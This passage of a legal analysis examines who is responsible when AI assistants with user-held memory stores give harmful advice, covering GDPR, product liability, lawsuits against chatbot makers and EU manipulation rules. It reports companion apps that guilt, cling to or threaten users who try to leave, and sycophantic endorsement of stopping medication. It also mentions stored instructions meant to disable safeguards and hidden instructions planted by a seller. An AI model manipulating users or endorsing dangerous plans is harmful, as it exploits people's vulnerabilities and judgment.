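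**A store on the user's own machine.** Dana now keeps her notes on her laptop and runs free software like PDS-Source. Nobody has to answer access requests for the store, and Dana doesn't need to make one because she can open the files. The software's developers probably have no duties under the GDPR, even if a bug loses her corrections. Once she connects a commercial assistant, its provider has the same duties as before for the entries it receives.

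If a thief takes the laptop, Dana would be responsible for handling the breach under Pandit's analysis, since she manages the equipment. As long as the notes are purely private, the exemption should mean she has no legal duty to report the breach, though she still has good reason to change her passwords.

In the original case, Dana rented a server, which falls between these two setups. Such hosting companies tend to describe themselves as processors and the customer as the responsible party. Pandit would consider Dana the controller of the storage if she managed the software herself, though the exemption would remove most of the consequences. Janssen and colleagues would treat her as a data subject throughout. The two views give the same practical result until she uses the server for something not purely private.

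If she also runs the model on her laptop, no company receives her data. This arrangement is the most private, but the GDPR gives her the least protection under it because she has nobody to exercise her rights against.

The store in the dinner example recorded that the user had fallen out with her sister. Suppose the sister learns of this and asks to see the entry. If the exemption covers the user, the user can refuse, just as she could refuse to show her diary. The sister can still write to the assistant's provider, which is a controller of any data it received about her.

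If a user's sister asks for a copy of her data, the provider may be unable to tell which user she is related to. It can decline the request if it demonstrates that it cannot identify her. Even if it can identify her, it must not hand over a copy that would harm the rights of others, such as the user's privacy. A controller normally has to inform people when it obtains their data from someone else, but there is an exception where this would take disproportionate effort. In practice, the sister would probably never have heard from the provider.

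A correction might not last either. If the sisters reconciled and the provider corrected its copy, the assistant could still retrieve the old entry from the user's store the next day. Only the user can correct the original, and on these facts she has no legal duty to do so.

The provider also needs a legal basis for processing the sister's data. When the user taps "allow," she consents only for herself, so the provider has to rely on another basis, such as its legitimate interests. Finding one is harder when the entry concerns a friend's illness, because the GDPR gives health data extra protection.

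Users can lose the household exemption through fairly ordinary behavior. If a self-employed hairdresser keeps notes on her clients' allergies in the same store as her recipes, she is a controller of those notes because they serve her business. She has to answer her clients' requests within a month, correct mistakes, and report a leak if it puts them at risk. Janssen and colleagues expect the same result when an app pays people to collect data about others, for instance by photographing them. It is less clear whether someone caring for a relative is a controller. Pandit thinks that a person who manages a pod for someone else may be a joint controller, but it would be hard to call keeping notes at home on a father's medicines anything but a household activity.

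### Why these roles do not decide who answers for the advice

The controller is responsible for how it handles personal data. Suppose Dana's store had held only true entries, including one that said she and her doctor would review the medicine in March, and the assistant had still encouraged her to stop taking it. Every company involved might have complied with the GDPR, but the advice would have been just as dangerous. A provider could also break the law by missing the deadline for an access request, without making any of the assistant's replies worse.

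Data protection law is relevant to harmful advice when bad data contribute to it, as in variants B and C. The duty of accuracy could support a claim for compensation, but Dana would have to link the provider's breach of that duty to her clot. Pandit also distinguishes responsibility under the GDPR, such as having to report a data breach, from liability.

The same separation applies to users. The hairdresser is the controller of her clients' notes, but this does not make her the author of the output an assistant produces from them. In variant A, the household exemption would free Dana from a controller's duties, but it does not affect whether she should have read the clinic's letter more carefully.

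## Who pays when an assistant causes harm

If Dana wanted compensation for her second clot, a product liability claim that the assistant was unsafe would be more natural than a claim under the GDPR. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective products cause, often without proof that anyone was careless. It developed around physical products such as faulty brakes and exploding bottles, and courts and legislators are still working out how it applies to software that gives advice.

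### Defects, misuse and shared fault

Under EU law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. American law varies by state but usually distinguishes flaws in manufacturing, design and warnings. Courts judge a design by what an ordinary consumer would expect, or by whether its risks outweigh its benefits. Dana's complaint would mostly be about design, since the provider could have built an assistant that mentions the doctor before it endorses stopping a blood thinner.

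Manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable use, which includes both the use they intended and predictable mistakes, such as those of a distracted factory worker. Misuse is use outside those bounds. In California, misuse defeats a claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Lesser misuse can still reduce the victim's compensation. Manufacturers have a similar defense, called alteration, if someone changed the product after it left their control.

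Under comparative fault, a court assigns each party a percentage of the fault and reduces the victim's compensation by her own percentage. A context store will probably matter most here, because the provider can blame the user for a false entry that she wrote or could have corrected.

### The new European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025, but it is unclear how many of the 27 countries will finish in time. A directive does not by itself give an injured person a claim against a company, so if Dana lived in a country that missed the deadline,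 its courts would apply the existing law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as they could.

Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. This exception should matter less each year for assistants, because the Directive treats a substantially modified product as essentially new, even when the modification is a software update.

The Directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or on a company's servers, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It does not treat information as a product, and the relevant recital mentions media files, e-books and mere source code. The Court of Justice drew a similar line under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed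 the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

A provider could argue that its assistant also only gave Dana bad advice. The stronger argument seems to be that the assistant differs from the newspaper, because its software generated the sentence and would probably generate similar ones for other users, while the newspaper printed a sentence someone had written. The Directive covers damage that software causes through its execution. It also keeps manufacturers liable when they design a product that can develop unexpected behavior and that behavior causes harm. But it does not directly address text that a person reads and acts on, so a court could side with the provider.

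### Whether a memory file is part of the product

Under the Directive, digital files as such are not products, and the rules do not apply to their content. A file of memories does seem to fit the Directive's definition of a component, which is any item, "tangible or intangible," that is integrated into a product or connected with it. Either way, Dana could not become liable as the file's manufacturer, because she wrote it for herself and never supplied it commercially.

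The service that stores and selects the entries is more likely than the entries themselves to count as a component. The European Parliament and Council give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. A report of a traffic jam is information, but the service that supplies such reports is a "related service." The law treats that service as a component because the product cannot perform one of its functions without it. A hosted context store does much the same for an assistant that promises personalized answers.

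A manufacturer is liable for a defective component only if the component is within its control. A component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplies it, consents to its connection, or presents someone else's component as part of its own product. For example, a company might sell a television as including a video app that the buyer must download from a third party. A manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands, or failing to prohibit a service.

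| How the assistant gets its memories | Who is liable for a defect in the memory service |
|---|---|
| The provider's own memory feature | The provider |
| An outside store that the provider presents as part of its assistant | Probably the provider and the store's maker |
| A commercial store that the user connects through an open protocol | Probably only the store's maker |
| Free memory software from hobbyists, installed by the user | Probably nobody under the Directive |

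The last row follows from an exception for free and open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity. Supplying software free of charge can still be a commercial activity if the supplier takes personal data in exchange and uses them for more than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. A provider that builds the hobbyists' software into its own product becomes liable for defects in that software.

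The table concerns defects in the memory service. The provider remains liable for defects in the assistant, and a court deciding whether the assistant is defective must consider how other products will foreseeably affect it. A provider that lets users connect any store can expect some entries to be false. An assistant that handles false entries dangerously could therefore be defective even if the provider had no control over the store.

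The provider might also argue that Dana modified its product by connecting her notes. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Personalized assistants are built to read material such as notes about a user's health, so the argument is weak for a provider that advertises the feature. Even a substantial modification would not make Dana a manufacturer, because that requires supplying the modified product or putting it into service commercially. A company that added thousands of instructions to a general assistant and sold the result as a health coach could well become a manufacturer.

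### What Dana would have to prove

Dana would have to prove that the assistant was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The assistant must be as safe as the public at large is entitled to expect, so her request that it not argue with her would not lower the standard. Once she presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court would have to require the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which may include new documents compiled from its records. If the provider refused, the court would presume that the assistant was defective.

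The provider can also ask for evidence, and the user of a context store holds much of it. Dana might have to produce the entries, their edit history and any log of what the assistant read. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, but she could still have to show much of her private store to the company she was suing. A user who deletes old versions for privacy may also delete the proof that software wrote the false entry.

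If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Dana only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The provider may rebut the resulting presumption of a defect or causal link. It can also point out that a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. Experiments in which other models handled the same memories more safely would support her case but wouldn't settle it.

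Another defense is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This would be hard to argue for sycophancy, because researchers have measured how stored memories increase it in many models.

The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm, along with damage to property and to data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses, so Theo, the hobby novelist who lost $4,000 on printing, would have no claim under it, however defective the assistant was.

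### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known US ruling on a chatbot as a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the federal district court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with fictional characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made the app, its founders and Google. The judge let most of the case continue. A court at that stage assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

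The companies argued that the app was a service and that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages and the decision to give characters human mannerisms. It did not allow product liability claims about the ideas or expressions in the app. The court was also "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

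Under this approach, Dana should base her case on how the assistant was built to treat stored entries and questions about medicines, rather than on the wording of one reply. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model because its design shows mainly in the words it generates.

Garcia's complaint also dealt with text that users supply. Users of the app could create characters and could write a persona for themselves, which affected how characters responded to them. Sewell used at least two personas. According to the complaint, custom characters still relied mainly on the company's programming and training data, and it was uncertain how much a persona influenced them. The court repeated these allegations without deciding what they meant for liability.

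The ruling on Google is more useful for makers of memory software. Garcia alleged that Google contributed technology to the app's model and provided the computing infrastructure it needed. In Florida, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. Even if the component was sound, its maker can be liable if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration created the defect. The court found that Garcia had alleged enough for the claim to proceed. By the same reasoning, a memory company that helped a provider fit its software to an assistant would face a greater risk of liability than one that only published a general tool.

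Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats the decision as part of a trend in which courts focus on design, first for social media and now for AI. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury heard her case. The ruling is one trial judge's view and does not bind other courts.

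### Raine and the claims about memory

Memory is more central to the lawsuit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, filed on behalf of his parents, makes two different allegations about memory.

They allege that memory made ChatGPT more influential. OpenAI turned the feature on by default, and Adam left it on. According to the complaint, ChatGPT then stored details of his values, beliefs and tastes and built "a comprehensive psychiatric profile," which it used to keep him engaged. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a similar claim for a man who survived an overdose during a manic episode.

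The parents also allege that ChatGPT failed to use its stored information about Adam to protect him. Its memory had recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline." They argue that a reasonable system would have treated the accumulated evidence as an emergency. ChatGPT instead followed instructions to assume good intentions in each new exchange.

A context store would affect these allegations differently. If the user wrote and held the profile, the provider could more easily deny having built it to keep him engaged. The provider might also know less about the danger, because it would see only the entries the store released. But if those entries included the user's age and repeated references to suicide, the model would have received the warning signs, and the provider could not plausibly blame where the profile was stored.

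OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had misused ChatGPT, because its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. The difficulty with this defense is that such misuse was foreseeable. A ban in the terms shows that the company had thought of the behavior, and a company that knows teenagers use its product can foresee use by any one of them.

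Dana only asked for support. Misuse would be a stronger defense against a user who had filled a context store with text designed to disable an assistant's safeguards, such as an instruction to answer as a doctor bound by no rules. People have tried such tricks since the first chatbots, so even this is foreseeable to some extent. But the user would have knowingly tried to defeat a protection, and a jury could reasonably assign him a large share of the fault.

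The real case most like Dana's began in October 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. They argue that ChatGPT was in effect practicing medicine without a license. If they can prove that it wrote the schedule, the link between the product and the harm will be more direct than in Dana's case, where the assistant only encouraged a plan she already had.

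*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general announced on October 14, and five private complaints from the same week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco on October 16. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reports that families were still waiting on December 1 to learn whether the company could be held legally responsible. No American jury appears to have decided yet whether an assistant's memory was a defect.

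### Blaming the AI, and blaming the user

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. A provider therefore cannot escape liability by claiming that its model acted on its own.

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. Because providers can't blame the AI, they have more reason to blame the user. A store full of the user's own statements is useful evidence against the user, and the provider would gain from attributing every entry to the user, whoever wrote it.

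The law also applies to people who use AI. If Dana had used the store to manage her father's medicines and he sued her over a clot, she could not defend herself by saying that the assistant had acted autonomously, though she could blame the provider's design.

When an assistant contributes to harming someone other than its user, that person usually bears no share of the fault that would reduce their damages. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman's allegation that the chatbot worsened the delusions of a man later arrested on charges including assault with a deadly weapon. She had reported him to OpenAI, which acknowledged that her report was serious but, she alleges, did not restrict his account. OpenAI could still try to place most of the fault on the man, but it could hardly blame her for what he had told ChatGPT. Providers can also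 deny that they foresaw what a user would do to others, as OpenAI has in the Florida State University shooting case reported by Law360.

### Whether Section 230 protects replies built on a user's text

Section 230 is a federal law from 1996 that protects online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Because of it, a social network is usually not liable for a user's defamatory post. The law does not protect a service from liability for information that it helped create or develop.

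An assistant that reads a context store could fall on either side of that line. If Dana asks to see her health plan and the assistant displays a paragraph that the supplement seller wrote, the seller provided the information and the assistant's provider has a good claim to protection. That claim is weaker if the assistant tells her in its own words that stopping the drug is a well-considered decision, because nobody else provided that sentence.

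Summaries are a harder case. A provider could argue that a model which condenses a user's notes is a neutral tool, like a search engine that shows an extract from a web page. The argument is stronger when the reply follows the stored text closely. But in 2008 a federal appeals court held that a roommate-matching website lost its protection for discriminatory questions that it required users to answer. The court asked whether a site had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. A faithful summary of Dana's notes would repeat the false statement about her doctor, but the encouragement to stop and the failure to suggest a phone call would be the provider's contribution.

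Plaintiffs can also sue over the product's design instead of a particular statement. In 2021, the same appeals court let parents sue Snapchat over a feature that displayed a user's speed, which they claimed had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously. The parents sued the company as a product designer rather than a publisher. Appeals courts do not appear to have settled how Section 230 applies to chatbots. The defendants in Garcia relied mainly on free speech and on the argument that the app was not a product.

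### What terms of use can do

A provider might try to avoid these disputes by having users accept responsibility for whatever is in their stores. In Europe, this would not work against a claim under the Directive, because no contract can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Warnings alone also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The Directive does let a small software company agree with the manufacturer that uses its software that the manufacturer will not seek repayment from it. Such an agreement changes which company bears the cost but does not affect the victim's claim.

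American law is less uniform, but courts generally do not let manufacturers use standard terms to escape product liability for physical injuries to consumers. Courts sometimes enforce waivers of negligence claims, for example at gyms and ski resorts, but California courts refuse to do so for services of great public importance, such as hospital care. It is an open question whether an assistant that millions of people ask about their health counts as such a service.

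In the Raine case, OpenAI also cited terms under which people use ChatGPT at their own risk and agree not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. Even if such terms do not block a lawsuit, they can influence how a jury divides fault. If a provider told users in its terms to check their entries every month, it could argue that Dana was careless not to. That argument should carry little weight if the provider knew that hardly anyone checked, or if it hid the entries behind a summary on its settings page.

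Terms can also send disputes to private arbitration or cap damages for financial losses. They do not normally bind someone who never accepted them, such as the woman in the stalking case.

### Dividing $100,000

Suppose Dana's damages come to $100,000, and a court finds the provider 60 percent at fault, the maker of the memory software 20 percent and Dana 20 percent. How much she receives depends on the liability rule and on whether both companies can pay.

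| Rule | Both companies can pay | The memory company is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault, each company pays only its own share | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Pure comparative fault, each company is liable for the whole award | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Comparative fault with a 50 percent cutoff, each company pays only its own share | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
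| EU Directive, if the court deducts Dana's 20 percent | $80,000 | $80,000 |

Under pure comparative fault, the victim receives something even if she was mostly to blame. Many states bar recovery once her share of the fault reaches a cutoff. In Georgia, she receives nothing if she is 50 percent or more at fault, while in Florida she receives nothing only if she is more than 50 percent at fault. Maryland, Virginia and a few other places keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault by the victim that helped cause the injury normally defeats a negligence claim. Dana, who was 20 percent at fault, would receive nothing under that rule.

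Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any liable defendant, who can then seek repayment from the others. The Directive uses this rule, so the victim does not bear the risk that a small memory company fails. It also lets a court reduce or refuse the award if the victim was at fault, but does not require it to.

California combines the two approaches in negligence cases. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as hospital bills, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering. If $70,000 of Dana's damages were economic and the memory company were bankrupt, the provider would owe her $56,000 (80 percent of the $70,000) plus $18,000 (60 percent of the remaining $30,000), for a total of $74,000.

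The 60, 20 and 20 percent shares fit variant C best, because in that variant the memory software kept Dana's mistake and lost her correction. The next table gives invented shares for all four variants, and juries could reasonably choose others. The last three columns show what Dana would receive if the supplement seller in variant D could not be found but everyone else could pay. The two American columns assume that each defendant pays only its own share, and the EU column assumes that the court finds the assistant defective and deducts Dana's share.

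| Variant | Provider | Memory company | Seller | Dana | Pure comparative fault | Georgia's cutoff | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Dana typed the entries | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| B: the assistant inferred them | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| C: the software distorted them | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
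| D: the seller wrote them | 50% | 0% | 30% | 20% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |

In variant A, the provider's share is still large because its model did not mention a doctor. The shares are so even that, in Georgia, a difference of one percentage point can mean she receives nothing instead of about half her damages.

In variant B, Dana bears a small share because she had some reason to know that her doctor had promised only a review. The memory company bears none because the provider's assistant wrote the entries itself.

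The American and European results differ most clearly in variant D. Where each defendant pays only its own share, Dana cannot recover the seller's $30,000 share if she cannot find him. Under the Directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the provider would owe the full $80,000 and could try to recover part of it from the seller.

All of this depends on the court knowing which variant it has. If the store kept no record of who wrote the entries, a jury might assume that Dana wrote them all. If the jury mistook variant B for variant A, she would lose $40,000 under pure comparative fault and $90,000 in Georgia.

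## Who must prevent manipulation

Compensation comes only after someone has been hurt. Lawmakers in Europe and some American states also require companies to prevent certain harms, including manipulation in Europe. A rule against manipulation has to distinguish it from ordinary influence, which is harder when the assistant pressures a user because of an instruction in the user's own context store.

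### Pressure that the user asked for

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits its weaknesses instead of giving her reasons. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) uses three features to identify it: hidden influence, exploitation of a vulnerability, and tailoring to the individual. A case can count as manipulation without all three. Persuasion argues openly for a position that the listener can judge on its merits. If the assistant had told Dana how often people with her history get a second clot, it would have been persuading her, even if the figures frightened her.

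The assistant's behavior was closer to sycophancy than to manipulation. It agreed with a plan Dana already had, and nothing in the case suggests that it was steering her. Flattery becomes manipulation when it serves a further purpose, such as when an assistant praises a user's judgment so that she renews her subscription. Sycophancy can do just as much damage, but a law against manipulation may not cover it.

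Mina, another invented user, wants to quit smoking. She writes in her context store: "When I say I want a cigarette, make me feel guilty. Don't let me off." The assistant then reminds her of a promise she made to her son. The reminder uses personal facts to exploit a weakness, so it has two of the three features. But nothing is hidden, because Mina knows what the assistant is doing. She chose it for her own purposes and can end it by deleting a line. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give a similar example of software that teaches a language through subliminal techniques. The Commission does not consider this manipulative if the software works transparently and the user freely consents.

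Mina's request covers guilt about cigarettes, but not invented test results or guilt about canceling the app, and it ends when she withdraws it. The request also has to come from her. If memory software had inferred from a few conversations that she "responds well to tough love," she would not have asked for anything, and the same reminder would be much closer to manipulation.

A companion might answer a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" The plea relies on guilt about a need that the user cannot verify, and if she stays, the benefit to the company is clearer than the benefit to her. Some users might enjoy a clingy character and ask for one. If the character pleads once and then lets her go, the case resembles Mina's, but her request does little to excuse a character that keeps her awake night after night.

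### How companion apps answer a goodbye

That plea comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a study of replies from six popular apps. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user for four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now," and recorded the answer. They did this 200 times on each app, and two of the researchers sorted the replies by hand.

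On PolyBuzz, 59 percent of replies were manipulative, compared with 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to be hurt, and describing physical restraint.

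The paper's abstract refers to "real farewells," but the study tested real apps with simulated users. This makes responsibility easier to assign, because each conversation started fresh. The apps had almost no personal context, so nobody could blame their replies on what a user had stored. On Character.ai, however, users create many of the characters, so some of the clinginess may have come from other users' descriptions rather than the company.

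De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Each then received one of six replies and could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
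|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Suggests she is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need her | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The abstract's claim that these tactics raised engagement "by up to 14×" is less dramatic than it sounds, because people who received the neutral reply sent almost no further messages. Still, every tactic clearly increased engagement. People stayed out of curiosity or wrote back in anger, and enjoyment did not explain the increase. In a sample of conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

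The hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") kept people longest and did not make them more likely to give up the app. Companies therefore can't rely on complaints to identify which tactics to remove, and a company that measures only engagement would keep the hint. The hint is also the hardest tactic to classify, because a friend might use the same words. Whether they are manipulative depends on whether the speaker has something more to say.

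An extra minute of chat does little harm, and these experiments did not follow anyone for long. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) studied longer relationships through interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed users into continuing, asked for care and started unwanted sexual exchanges. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The study shows that the pressure can go well beyond one awkward reply, but it cannot show how common this is because the researchers recruited partly through online posts about such relationships.

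AI companions can let users leave without pressuring them to stay. In a test dialogue from *CompanionSafe* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave a departing user the receipt he had asked for and did not try to keep him. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too heavily on companions, recommends that companions show no jealousy, neediness or distress when a user leaves.

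### What the European ban covers

The EU AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines on these bans are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation of any person. It applies to anyone who markets, puts into service or uses an AI system that meets all of the following conditions.

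The ban applies only if the system uses a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. "Purposefully" is misleading, because no human has to intend the manipulation. The European Commission explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from training that rewards it for pleasing people. The ban does not apply to incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

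The technique must also materially distort a person's behavior, or aim to, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, causing her to make a decision she otherwise would not have made. An assistant's wording alone is weak evidence of this effect. Shen and colleagues measured how much the beliefs of 1,035 people changed when they discussed everyday problems with GPT-4o, which had a hidden aim in some conversations. Scores from four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion did not track the size of the change.

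Authorities normally consider a system's effect on an average member of the group it targets. The European Commission allows them to consider a specific individual instead when the manipulation is highly personalized. This matters for context stores because a message that draws on one woman's bereavement might not affect the average user.

Finally, the distorted behavior must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to, and there must be a plausible link between the technique, the behavior and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the American policy group Future of Privacy Forum, counts this link as a separate condition. The harm can be physical, financial or psychological, and can build up over time.

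Most goodbye replies fall outside the Article 5 ban because they don't meet its requirement of significant harm. In the European Commission's examples, the ban covers a companion that makes users emotionally dependent in a way that could lead to suicidal behavior, but not one whose human-like features make people use it more but are unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. A company can't easily tell in advance which of these it has built, because dependence develops over months. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by a law clinic and the European consumer organization, concludes that Article 5 has limited use against companions, partly because the harm requirement often leaves out psychological harm. The Commission's guidelines do include such harm, so the difficulty is more in proving it than in how the rule is worded.

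Mina's assistant clearly falls outside the ban. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The ban doesn't cover it because temporary discomfort is not significant harm and the health benefits outweigh it.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts a person's behavior in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It does not require proof that the system impaired an informed decision, since these people may be less able to make one. An AI companion that fosters unhealthy attachment in children could fall under this ban. The European Commission excludes loneliness from the specific social situations because anyone can be lonely. A lonely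 adult therefore has to rely on Article 5(1)(a), although loneliness draws many people to companions.

The Digital Omnibus, a regulation of July 2026, added two bans to Article 5. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they cover child sexual abuse material and sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Neither ban concerns emotional pressure. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that both took effect on December 2. The regulation also postponed many duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. It did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That notice helps against deception, but a user who knows that her companion is software can still feel guilty about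 leaving it.

### Providers, deployers and private users

The AI Act assigns these duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, which means deciding whether and how to use it. People who use AI for a personal, non-professional activity are not deployers.

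Dana and Mina are therefore not deployers, whatever is in their stores. The self-employed hairdresser who kept notes on her clients' allergies would be a deployer if she used an assistant to advise them, because anyone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally. The European Commission adds that criminal activity is never purely personal, so a man who used a companion to defraud people could not claim the exemption.

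The exemption for private users does not help the system's provider. The European Commission expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to take proportionate steps against manipulation that it can reasonably foresee, such as safer design, technical safeguards and user controls. It also wants authorities to consider who is best placed to prevent the harm, which resembles the least-cost avoider principle. So a private user who writes instructions that weaken an assistant's safeguards breaches no deployer's duty, but the provider still has to plan for users who do this.

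### Whether the user's text breaks the link

A provider could argue that the harm came from the store, not its system. The European Commission accepts that some causes are external. In its example, a person becomes depressed because of events in her life that the provider could neither control nor reasonably foresee, and the Commission does not attribute her depression to the system. Those events are unknown and lie outside her interactions with the system.

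Once the store releases an entry to the assistant, that entry becomes part of the model's input. If it records that the user's mother has just died, the model has that information when it generates a message urging the user to stay. Entries that the store never released are still external. The more context the assistant receives, the harder it can be for the provider to argue in its defense that the user's vulnerability was unforeseeable. The Commission lists messages tailored to someone's personal data as an example of a manipulative technique.

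Unlike facts, instructions can supply the manipulative technique itself. Suppose a user writes, "You are Leo, my jealous boyfriend. Make a scene whenever I try to go." If she wrote this knowingly and can stop it, Leo's first scene is influence she asked for. But people have given chatbots personas for years, so the provider can foresee such an instruction and some of its consequences. If Leo's scenes drive her to stop seeing her friends, the provider would have to show that it took reasonable precautions, such as training the model to drop the act when a user seems distressed. The provider seems to avoid responsibility only when the user knowingly chose the technique, the provider took such precautions, and the harm was still hard to foresee.

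The supplement seller in variant D of Dana's case did not supply or use the assistant, so he is neither its provider nor its deployer. EU consumer law against misleading commercial practices is a better way to hold him responsible. The provider would have a poor excuse if the assistant obeyed him, since hidden instructions in documents are a well-known problem.

### Companion laws in California and New York

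American states have passed narrower laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, along with some video game characters and simple voice assistants. Its duties fall on the "operator," meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. In *California companion chatbot bill*, the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads this as including a business that deploys a chatbot another company built.

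An operator must tell users that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Before letting the companion talk to anyone, the operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Annual reports to the state begin in July 2027. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

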